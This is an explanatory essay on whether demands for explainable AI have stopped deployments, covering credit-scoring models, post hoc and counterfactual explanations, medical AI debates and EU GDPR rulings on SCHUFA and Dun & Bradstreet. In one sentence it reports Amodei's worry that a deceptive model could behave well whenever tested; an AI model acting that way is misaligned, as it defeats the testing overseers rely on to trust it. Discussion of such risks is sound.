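# Did the Demand for Explainable AI Ever Block a Deployment?

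## What was demanded, and what would count as a blocked deployment

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the effort to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use the systems, oversee them or are affected by them. The term covers a field of research and a set of demands. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which some scholars read as giving people a right to an explanation of decisions that computers make about them. In the same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Courts, bank supervisors and medical regulators have since made their own demands. The worry behind these demands is that organisations will hand serious decisions, such as who gets a loan or bail, to systems that nobody can account for.

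Some people feared that demands for explainable AI would keep useful systems out of service, and others hoped they would keep out bad ones. Both groups assumed that the demands could stop a deployment. Testing that assumption requires being clear about what counts as stopping one and why a system was hard to explain.

### One loan, decided twice

Lending is a convenient example because researchers have tried simple and complex models on the same loan records. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues built a traditional scorecard to predict which customers would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data came from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, and covered 10,459 customers who had asked for a credit line secured on their homes.

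Their scorecard uses 16 variables. Every applicant starts at 385 points, and each variable adds or subtracts a few. A score of 500 stands for odds of 50 to 1 that the customer will not fall that far behind, and every further 20 points doubles the odds. Take an invented applicant, and a lender that refuses anyone below 400:

| Characteristic | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 385 |
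| Risk score from an outside agency | 75 | +5 |
| Average age of credit accounts | 90 months | +8 |
| Share of card and similar credit limits in use | 65% | −13 |
| Share of accounts never overdue | 90% | −4 |
| The other twelve variables together | | 0 |
| Total | | 381 |

The lender refuses the loan, and anyone with the points table can see why. Heavy use of existing credit took 13 points off the applicant's score, more than any other item shown. If the applicant had been using only a quarter of their credit limits, that item would have added 8 points instead, bringing the total to 402, and the lender would have approved the loan.

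A lender could instead give the same kind of data to a neural network. FICO's records hold 23 pieces of information on each customer. In a modest network with two layers of 100 units, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function. The second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a last unit turns the result into a probability of default. Such a network contains 12,601 adjustable numbers. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the layout and the learning procedure, but training sets these numbers. The lender can print out all of them and still not know why the applicant failed, because the effect of using 65% of a credit limit depends on the other 22 inputs, and no single weight stands for "borrows too much".

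The network can still be accurate. A lender can measure accuracy without knowing how the network makes its predictions, by comparing them with the outcomes of loans kept out of the training data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Its main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, averaged 0.715, and a plain neural network averaged 0.740. The best method, a large pretrained network called TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764 and beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

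That gap is real but modest, and on some data it nearly disappears. Bücker and colleagues found that complex models did only slightly better than their scorecard on the FICO records. They credit the data's simple structure and the analysts' careful manual preparation, which a benchmark that runs dozens of methods through one automatic pipeline does not reproduce. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a software toolkit, includes a model for the same FICO data made up of two rules with three conditions each. It classified 72% of cases correctly, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports a model for the same contest that people can follow throughout, with no loss of accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy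 and interpretability must trade off. The 2026 benchmark shows that this is too strong as a general rule for loan data, but she is right that a lender should test for the trade-off before assuming it.

### Secrecy and complexity

A system is opaque when the people who use it, oversee it or are subject to it cannot account for its outputs. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time. The scorecard can therefore be clear to the bank's analyst but opaque to the customer. If the lender does not disclose the points table, an applicant assessed by the scorecard may be no better off than one assessed by the network.

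Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately withholds how a system works, however simple it is. The second is a lack of technical skill among the people examining it. The third is complexity, where machine learning and the scale at which it operates produce a model too intricate to follow, even with full access. Secrecy and complexity matter most for deployment, because an outside expert can often make up for missing skill.

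Secret models and complicated models are easy to confuse because both are called "black boxes." Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The company that owns it keeps the formula secret as proprietary. Yet she reports that three simple rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest equally well, so the task does not seem to require a complicated model.

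A judge can order a lender to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure does not make a complex model understandable. A lender that hands over a neural network's 12,601 weights has complied with the order without explaining how the model reaches its decisions. A ruling against a secret formula is therefore poor evidence that anyone would have blocked a neural network because of its complexity.

### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

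An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. The scorecard and short decision trees are examples. Rudin doubts that any single definition will fit every field, but says that developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form. For instance, they may allow only a few variables, or require the predicted risk to move in one direction as a given variable rises.

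A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a model has produced its output, and it may not match what the model computed. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the two best-known techniques, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so a customer might learn how much income and credit history each contributed to the score. LIME makes many small changes to one applicant's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results around that one case.

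Rudin objects to these methods partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model, so a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the applicant cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may compute them differently from the model. Criminal history and age correlate with race in US data, so a method could attribute a re-arrest prediction to the defendant's race when the model never used race. Bücker and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that post hoc methods can make complex credit models about as understandable as a scorecard. They may be right for a bank checking which variables matter in general, but an applicant disputing one refusal has more reason to agree with Rudin.

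A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To produce such an explanation from a neural network, the lender searches for a small change in the inputs that flips the decision, while holding everything else constant. The lender has to run the model but doesn't have to understand or publish it. The applicant learns what would have changed the result, but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. There are also usually several possible counterfactuals, and some involve changes the applicant cannot make.

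Which of these is enough depends on who is asking. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role and finds that their aims differ and sometimes conflict. The person affected wants grounds to contest the decision, or advice on how to get a better one. The lender may resist explaining this, because an applicant who knows how the score works could game it. The operator, here a loan officer, needs to know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. DARPA's programme was aimed at this user. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the goal as enabling people to tell when a system would succeed, when it would fail and when to trust it.

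Regulators want to check that a model is sound and lawful, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. Developers want to find faults, some of which they can find without an explanation. Baesens and colleagues needed only to compare predictions with outcomes to find that TabPFN-3, their most accurate model, underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets.

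### Four effects and a test

If a bank wants to deploy the neural network, the demand for explanation can affect the project in four ways. The system is *blocked* if someone with authority, whether the bank's own validators or an outside supervisor, refuses to allow its deployment. It is *withdrawn* if it is deployed and later taken out of use, say because of a lawsuit. It is *redesigned* if the developers change it to comply, perhaps by replacing the network with a scorecard or by adding a method that generates reasons for each refusal. It is *never proposed* if nobody attempts the project because they expect trouble.

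A redesign can be very small. When Bücker and colleagues built their scorecard, an automatic procedure produced bands in which risk did not fall steadily with the time since a customer's last missed payment. That is awkward to explain to a regulator, and FICO's rules for the data required a steady relationship, so the analysts merged two bands by hand to remove the irregularity.

Whichever group a case falls into, the test of whether opacity caused it is whether the same system would have gone ahead had it been explainable, with everything else unchanged. Suppose a supervisor rejects the bank's network, objecting that nobody can explain it and that it unlawfully refuses more women than men. With a perfect explanation, the network would still refuse more women and the supervisor would still reject it, so opacity did not decide the outcome.

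A bank's validators may also reject a model for "inadequate validation" when the real reason is that they could not understand it, and a search for the word "explainability" would miss such cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that many rules on how banks manage their models never mention explainability, although the requirements on documentation, validation and oversight imply it.

Like a counterfactual explanation, the test changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Nobody can rerun a court case the way a lender reruns a model, so the answer has to come from the reasons judges and officials gave and from what happened next. If a system returned to service once its owner had disclosed or explained it, opacity was probably the obstacle. Replacing the network with a scorecard is not a clean comparison, because accuracy may change along with clarity.

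Sometimes a demand for explanation exposes a different defect, such as a wrong formula or a biased input, and that defect then ends the system. The test fits these cases badly. It correctly attributes the outcome to the defect, but the defect might have gone unnoticed without the demand.

Projects that were dropped before anyone proposed them are the hardest to assess, because they leave no record such as a refusal letter or a court judgment. The evidence for them is indirect. Bücker and colleagues say that demands for transparency keep logistic regression in use and leave the power of newer methods partly untapped. But their own results suggest another reason for keeping it, since the newer methods offered little advantage on their data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call the lack of explainability an obstacle to adoption and observe that financial firms are cautious about using AI in critical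 business. Firms could be cautious for other reasons, such as cost or poor data, and blame explainability because it is a respectable reason to give.

Comparing firms under different rules would give better evidence. Baesens and colleagues remark that many financial technology companies, which face lighter regulation than banks, have used advanced AI to win lending business. This is what one would expect if the rules held banks back. But these companies also tend to be younger, with newer computer systems and different customers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the demand for explanation. "Never proposed" may be the largest of the four effects or may cover almost no cases, and a claim either way should rest on a comparison of this kind.

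### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- April 2016: The EU adopts the GDPR.
- July 2016: Wisconsin's Supreme Court lets judges consult COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits.
- August 2016: DARPA invites proposals for its explainable AI programme.
- May 2017: The DARPA programme begins.
- May 2018: The GDPR starts to apply.
- February 2020: A court in The Hague strikes down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud detection system.
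- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- August 2021: The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issues a handbook on bank models that covers AI.
- May 2022: The US consumer finance regulator says lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusals.
- September 2022: The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues final guidance on software that supports clinical decisions.
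- May 2023: Britain's bank supervisor publishes principles for managing model risk.
- December 2023: The EU's Court of Justice rules that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- December 2024: The Swiss regulator FINMA makes explainability a key point for banks using AI, as cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* recounts.
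- February 2025: The EU's Court of Justice rules on what explanation people can demand of an automated credit assessment.
- July 2025: The European Commission consults on rules for AI in drug manufacturing.
- September 2025: The Bank for International Settlements publishes *Managing explanations*.
- 2026: US bank regulators replace SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk.

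## Three answers to the question and who gives them

Some people hold that opacity has kept AI out of important work. Others think the demand for explanation stopped almost nothing, because the legal duties were vague, organisations could meet them on paper, or officials accepted proof of good performance instead. A third, more moderate answer is that the demand affected which system an organisation deployed more often than whether it deployed one. Most of these writers were addressing related subjects, such as legal remedies or medical ethics. Their arguments imply an answer about deployments, but the writers rarely name a specific system that somebody refused or approved.

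### Opacity keeps AI out of important uses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, states this view most boldly in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes modern AI models as grown more than built, because training sets their inner workings. These models are so complex that when one summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake when it is usually accurate.

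Amodei writes that organisations do not use AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He calls the inability to see inside a model "literally a legal blocker" for some applications, such as mortgage assessment, where he says the law requires explainable decisions.

A power station would still reject a model that made rare, disastrous errors even if its developers could explain it, so opacity is only part of the reason for caution. A legal duty to explain, however, could keep out even a model that never erred. The mortgage claim is therefore the purer case of opacity blocking AI, and it depends on what the law requires lenders to tell refused applicants. Amodei does not name a lender that wanted to use an opaque model and could not. He is well placed to hear why customers hold back, but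 he also has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage in industries where explaining decisions is especially important.

The US military had a related worry nine years earlier. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals for its research programme, starts from the premise that the effectiveness of autonomous systems "will be limited by the machine's inability to explain its decisions". Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps that people could more or less read, so a program could print those steps as an explanation. Those programs were expensive to build and failed in messy real conditions. Learned models worked better but had no readable steps to print. An intelligence analyst whose software flags some activity for investigation needs to know why it was flagged, and a test operator needs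 to know when an autonomous vehicle will fail before sending it on a mission.

DARPA's claim is milder than Amodei's. An army can deploy a system of limited effectiveness, and the harm comes later, when an analyst ignores good recommendations or acts on bad ones. But DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the hardest to explain. If that is right, any institution that insists on explanations gives up performance, and people lose the benefits of a better model even if no regulator blocks a deployment.

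### The demand stopped almost nothing

The legal argument for this answer goes back to Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a law journal article published after the EU adopted the GDPR but before the regulation applied. It makes a pessimistic forecast about whether a right to an explanation would help people.

Edwards and Veale first argue that few people could invoke the right to an explanation. The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions applies only when an organisation makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Most systems that seriously affect people's lives advise a human instead, such as those that produce risk scores for US judges. The phrase "right to an explanation" rests on the regulation's preamble, whose legal force is uncertain, and a company can object that an explanation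 would reveal trade secrets. EU law had included a similar right to information since 1995, but people had hardly used it.

They apply the rules to a real case. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched two websites for 2,184 names associated with race. On one of them, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. It is unclear whether Sweeney could have demanded an explanation from Google, because the software may have made a decision about a group rather than about her, and seeing an advert may not count as a significant effect. She would have a stronger claim if the decision used data about race, but she would need the explanation to find out whether it did.

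Even a successful request might not help much, because people often want the decision undone rather than explained. Mario Costeja González, who won the EU court case that established the "right to be forgotten", wanted Google to remove a link about an old debt and had no apparent interest in why it ranked so high. Edwards and Veale compare explanation rights to online consent, where ticking a box under an unread privacy policy makes the data collection lawful. They fear a "transparency fallacy", in which organisations hand over explanations that people lack the time or expertise to use. But they accept that an explanation could help someone overturn a refusal of credit or bail.

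Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), adds that meaningful information about a model's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought". The earlier article points to methods such as LIME, which query a model from outside and so are less likely to expose trade secrets. If regulators accept such explanations, a lender can keep its neural network, and the duty to explain is little obstacle to deployment.

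Another reason to expect few refusals is that good test results can take the place of an explanation, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would stop it from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work.

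London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can trust an explanation because the relevant causes are well understood. Where the causes are not well understood, he would restrict a model to tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, compare it with existing care in patient trials, and keep auditing it. More patients would die if medicine preferred a simpler model that misses more disease. London was arguing about what medicine ought to accept, so his argument explains a lack of refusals only if regulators agree with him.

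Several writers have answered London. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the comparison with drugs misguided and offers a better one, the radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because someone has to understand how it can fail. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a doctor who cannot give reasons fails the patient even when the result is reliable. He would allow black boxes when the patient's situation is dire or the doctor can confirm the result independently. *"Just" Accuracy* (2022) accepts London's point about the gaps in medical knowledge but argues that allocating medical resources fairly requires explanations. That seems right, because a patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else has a complaint about fairness that a patient taking lithium does not.

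*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the whole debate and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but the case against all unexplained medical AI much weaker. Even the strongest of these replies concerns what doctors should do, and none shows that a hospital rejected a system.

### The demand changes which systems go into use

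If a lender can satisfy a demand for explanation by switching to a scorecard that predicts just as well, the demand changes the model but doesn't stop the lending. Rudin, who objects to post hoc explanations and wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, thinks such a switch is usually possible. She cites her results on re-arrest and credit data, along with a general reason to expect accurate simple models to exist, which she calls the Rashomon set argument.

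A dataset's Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is close to that of the most accurate model anyone can build from the data, for example within one percentage point. Limited data isn't enough to identify the best of them, so the set is often large, and its models may make different predictions about the same person. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to follow. Such a model is likely but not guaranteed, and somebody still has to find it.

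CORELS, the program that produced Rudin's three-rule model of re-arrest, searches for a list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. An invented list of three rules with a 34% error rate scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of twenty rules with a 30% error rate scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the program prefers the short list. The search can be extremely slow in general, but CORELS finished it for the Florida re-arrest data in under a minute.

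Rudin also argues that a readable model can become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions.

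Rudin suggests two laws that would put this into practice. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker law would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both would push organisations towards redesign, though she concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

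By Rudin's own account, organisations could do all this but mostly had not. Her findings on COMPAS had not slowed the US justice system's move towards proprietary models, and she sees no obvious way for a company to make money from three public rules. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. If so, simple models often go unproposed. Rudin also doubts that the GDPR will change this, because it is unclear whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model. Her view of the current law is closer to Edwards and Veale's than her hopes for redesign suggest.

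The main objection to Rudin is that simple models sometimes predict worse. DARPA illustrated the "inherent tension" it saw between performance and explainability with a graph that ranked methods on both, with no data and no units on the axes. Rudin called the graph "phony baloney" in slides for a 2021 Federal Reserve conference, and Gunning and Aha describe their version as "notional". She is right about the graph, but the 2026 credit benchmark counts against her broader claim. At a conference in April 2026, she argued that the trade-off is "often" simply wrong (INFORMS, 2026), which is easier to defend.

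Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as loan records. For photographs, she points to networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or throat with parts of training images. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but they are much less interpretable than a points table. They learn their own measure of similarity, so a person can see which parts they matched but cannot calculate the similarity by hand.

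People may also understand simple models less well than Rudin assumes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two interpretable models with two black boxes on two public tasks. The tasks were predicting which Portuguese students would fail and valuing houses in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect. Participants read a profile and guessed what the model would predict, or read the prediction and picked the variable that mattered most. Those working with black boxes did at least as well as those working with interpretable models. People shown a decision tree often chose the variable at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was the most important.

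The two kinds of model in the study had similar overall accuracy, as Rudin would expect. But the black boxes did better on precision in the top 25%, which is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases the model ranked highest. A school that can tutor only a quarter of its students would tutor those ranked highest, so it would have a real reason to choose the black box.

Bell and colleagues tested whether people understood what a model does, but not whether they could check how it reached a result. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A judge looking at a three-rule list can notice that the defendant's age is wrong. For contesting a decision, being able to catch such errors may matter more than being able to guess the model's output.

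### Where the answers part

The first dispute is whether opacity was the deciding reason a system was not deployed. Good evidence would be a case where decision-makers accepted that a model was accurate and lawful but rejected it only because nobody could explain it. A judgment against a secret formula would not support Amodei, because his argument is about systems too complex to explain.

People also disagree about whether the law requires anything that an opaque model cannot supply. Amodei thinks mortgage law does. Edwards and Veale think developers can provide more than people suppose. The answer depends on what regulators and courts accept, because the same wording can be read as requiring a general description or a faithful account of one decision. A lender using a neural network can comply if they accept post hoc explanations, but has to redesign the system or give it up if they reject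 such explanations for failing to match the model.

London would accept tests in place of explanations when the tests measure the right outcome. Rudin worries that a model can score well for a bad reason that the test misses. She cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which reflects the equipment used rather than the patient's illness. Amodei worries that a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone tests it, and he likens relying on its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Evidence for these worries would be systems that passed their tests, went into use and then failed in a way that an explanation would have exposed. A long record of tested but unexplained systems working safely would favour London.

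Experiments can test whether explanations help. Gunning and Aha describe DARPA's plan to have people perform a task with a system that explains itself fully, partly or not at all, and with a leading system that cannot explain itself. The researchers would measure how satisfied people were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the system when they should. Satisfaction is weak evidence that explanations help, since people can like an explanation that misleads them. If explanations do not improve decisions, DARPA's premise is doubtful. Edwards and Veale also raise a problem that an average result could hide. A simplified explanation fits typical cases best, and the people who ask for one may be unusual. Edwards and Veale knew of no research on whether this happens.

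People also disagree about how many projects were never proposed, which would include much of the AI that Amodei describes as "simply not used". A change in the rules would offer some evidence. If explanation duties were holding lenders back, lenders should use complex models more soon after a regulator relaxes those duties, and their use should rise faster than at similar lenders whose rules stayed the same. Rudin's weaker proposal would also provide evidence about simple models, because it would require organisations to record whether they had tried one.

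Finally, the record may not apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A credit model does one task, and the lender eventually learns who repaid, but a frontier model has no fixed list of tasks. That makes London's rule of approving a system only for tested uses difficult to apply. Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply, because nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a frontier model. If replacement is impossible, a strict demand for explanation leaves fewer options besides blocking the model or dropping the demand.

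However, frontier models can write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before an answer, and a credit network cannot. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes reasoning that a model has to write down to solve a hard problem from explanations it has learned to give. The learned explanations could disappear, and future designs may reason in hidden numerical states that nobody can read. Evidence from older systems would apply best to frontier models if regulators treat chains of thought as they treated post hoc explanations, and if organisations with a duty to explain already use frontier models despite their opacity.

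## The GDPR "right to explanation": from disputed reading to court ruling

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an organisation has to explain when software alone makes a serious decision about someone. Scholars had argued since 2016 about whether people had any right to such an explanation, mainly because the EU's legislators had put their clearest words on the subject in a non-binding part of the GDPR. Edwards and Veale thought developers could explain more than people supposed. Amodei believes the law keeps opaque models out of some lending.

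### What the regulation provides

Four of the five relevant provisions are articles, which bind organisations directly. The fifth is a recital, a numbered paragraph that precedes the articles and that courts use to interpret them.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | An organisation collects data from the person | Notice of any solely automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences |
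| Article 14 | It obtains the data from someone else | The same, normally within a month |
| Article 15 | The person asks | The same, plus a copy of their data |
| Article 22 | It makes a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effect | A right not to be subject to the decision, with three exceptions |
| Recital 71 (not binding) | As for Article 22 | Safeguards that include "an explanation of the decision reached" |

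Article 22 defines which decisions are covered, and Articles 13 to 15 set out what the organisation must tell people about them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

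If a lender's website refuses loans without any employee looking at the application, the lender must qualify for one of the exceptions, tell applicants about the automated decision in advance, answer their questions about its logic and offer them a human review. Recital 71 gives almost exactly this example of a significant decision.

Article 22 restricts automation whatever the model, so it applies equally to the 16-variable scorecard and the neural network. If a regulator stopped the website because no exception applied, opacity would not be the cause, and the lender could not get it reinstated by explaining the model. Opacity matters under Articles 13 to 15. A national data protection authority can fine an organisation that breaches them up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can also ban it from processing the data. European authorities have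 therefore been able to shut down an unexplained system since May 2018.

### The scholars' dispute

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman introduced machine learning researchers to the phrase "right to explanation" in a 2016 workshop paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected the regulation to affect industry greatly, because its limits on automated decisions might prohibit many of the algorithms then used for credit, insurance and advertising. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a reader could tell which factors matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

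Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision, which is possible only after the decision has been made. A lender gives a general explanation when it tells all applicants that it considers the age of their accounts and how much of their credit they use. It gives a specific one when it tells a refused applicant that using 65% of their credit limits lowered their score by 13 points.

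Wachter and her co-authors argued that the GDPR requires only a general explanation of how a system works, not an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but the binding list of safeguards in Article 22 does not. The European Parliament had wanted it in the article, and the negotiators moved it to the recital, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Organisations must give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, usually before they have made any decision. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the other two articles, including "envisaged consequences", which seems to refer to future effects. Wachter and her co-authors did not welcome this result and recommended that legislators add a real right to explanation.

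Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought the argument over Recital 71 had distracted people from the binding text. Articles 13 to 15 already require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they took to mean information the person can use. At the least, it should help people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. A loan applicant, for example, would struggle to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it.

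They also doubted that general and specific explanations are separate. Most models always give the same output for the same inputs, so a complete description of the system, together with the applicant's data, also explains the individual decision. This works well for the scorecard, because an applicant with the points table can add up their own 381 points. But the neural network's weights would only let the applicant reproduce the refusal, not find the reason for it.

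Wachter and her co-authors argued more convincingly about the recital and the drafting history than about Article 15. Most people ask about an automated decision after it has gone against them, and a general description of the system would do little to help them contest it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on the idea of counterfactual explanations, which they offered as a useful practice whether or not the law required it. They wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. Their method searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

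λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y is the output needed for approval. The first term penalises alterations that do not lead to approval. The second term, d, measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y.

To compare changes in different units, the method divides each change by how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose use of credit limits typically varies by 20 percentage points and average account age by 30 months. The network would approve the applicant if their credit use fell from 65% to 45%, a distance of 20/20 = 1, or if their accounts averaged 150 months instead of 90, a distance of 60/30 = 2. The method reports the change in credit use because its distance is smaller, and the applicant can also make that change this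 year.

### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay, and the lenders decide how to use them. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions about anyone.

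If the Court of Justice had accepted this, refused applicants would have had no way to require an explanation of their score. The bank, which made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. But in December 2023 the court ruled, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises it, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

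The SCHUFA ruling weakened Edwards and Veale's forecast that the word "solely" would exclude most important systems from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. An agency that only supplies scores can now have all the duties under those rules if its customers rely heavily enough on the scores.

SCHUFA continued to score people after the ruling. It had defended the secrecy of its formula in court for years, but in 2025 it announced a new score, from 100 to 999 points, that uses 12 published criteria so that consumers can calculate their own result. This is the kind of redesign Rudin recommends. The ruling was probably one of several reasons for the change, since SCHUFA also faced public criticism and a German government plan for new rules on scoring.

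### What an organisation has to explain

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an organisation has to explain. That question arose in Austria after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld part of the answer as a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

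According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used, and how. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. Arthur Cox note that the organisation may also have to hand over data it has created about the customer, such as their credit profile.

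The judges held that neither an algorithm on its own nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is a concise and intelligible explanation, so Dun & Bradstreet could not have complied by sending the customer either one. The customer needs to be able to understand the decision and challenge it, and few people could do that with a page of formulas. A lender that sent a refused applicant the network's 12,601 weights would fail to comply for the same reason.

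A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had a general rule denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

On the main question, the court sided with Selbst and Powles. The judges held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the result, and reasoned, as the two scholars had, that people need the information to contest a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had been right that Recital 71 creates no right by itself, but the ruling did not depend on the recital creating one.

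### Could a complex model meet the standard?

The lender with the neural network can easily meet most of the standard. It can list the 23 pieces of information that went into the network, and it can rerun the network with altered data and report what would have changed the result. A letter to the invented applicant might explain that the network used their credit records, that it would have approved them at 45% credit use instead of 65%, and that older accounts would have changed the result only at an average age of 150 months. The applicant can check the 65% against their own statements. If they had paid off a card that the records still show as full, they have grounds for a challenge.

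The word "actually" may cause more problems. A counterfactual is fairly safe because the lender can confirm it by running the network on the altered data. SHAP and LIME are riskier because a lender that passed on an unfaithful result would be describing a procedure it had not applied. The court did not rule on either method or settle how many counterfactuals are enough. A single one shows the applicant one way to get approved but may omit the factor that counted most against them.

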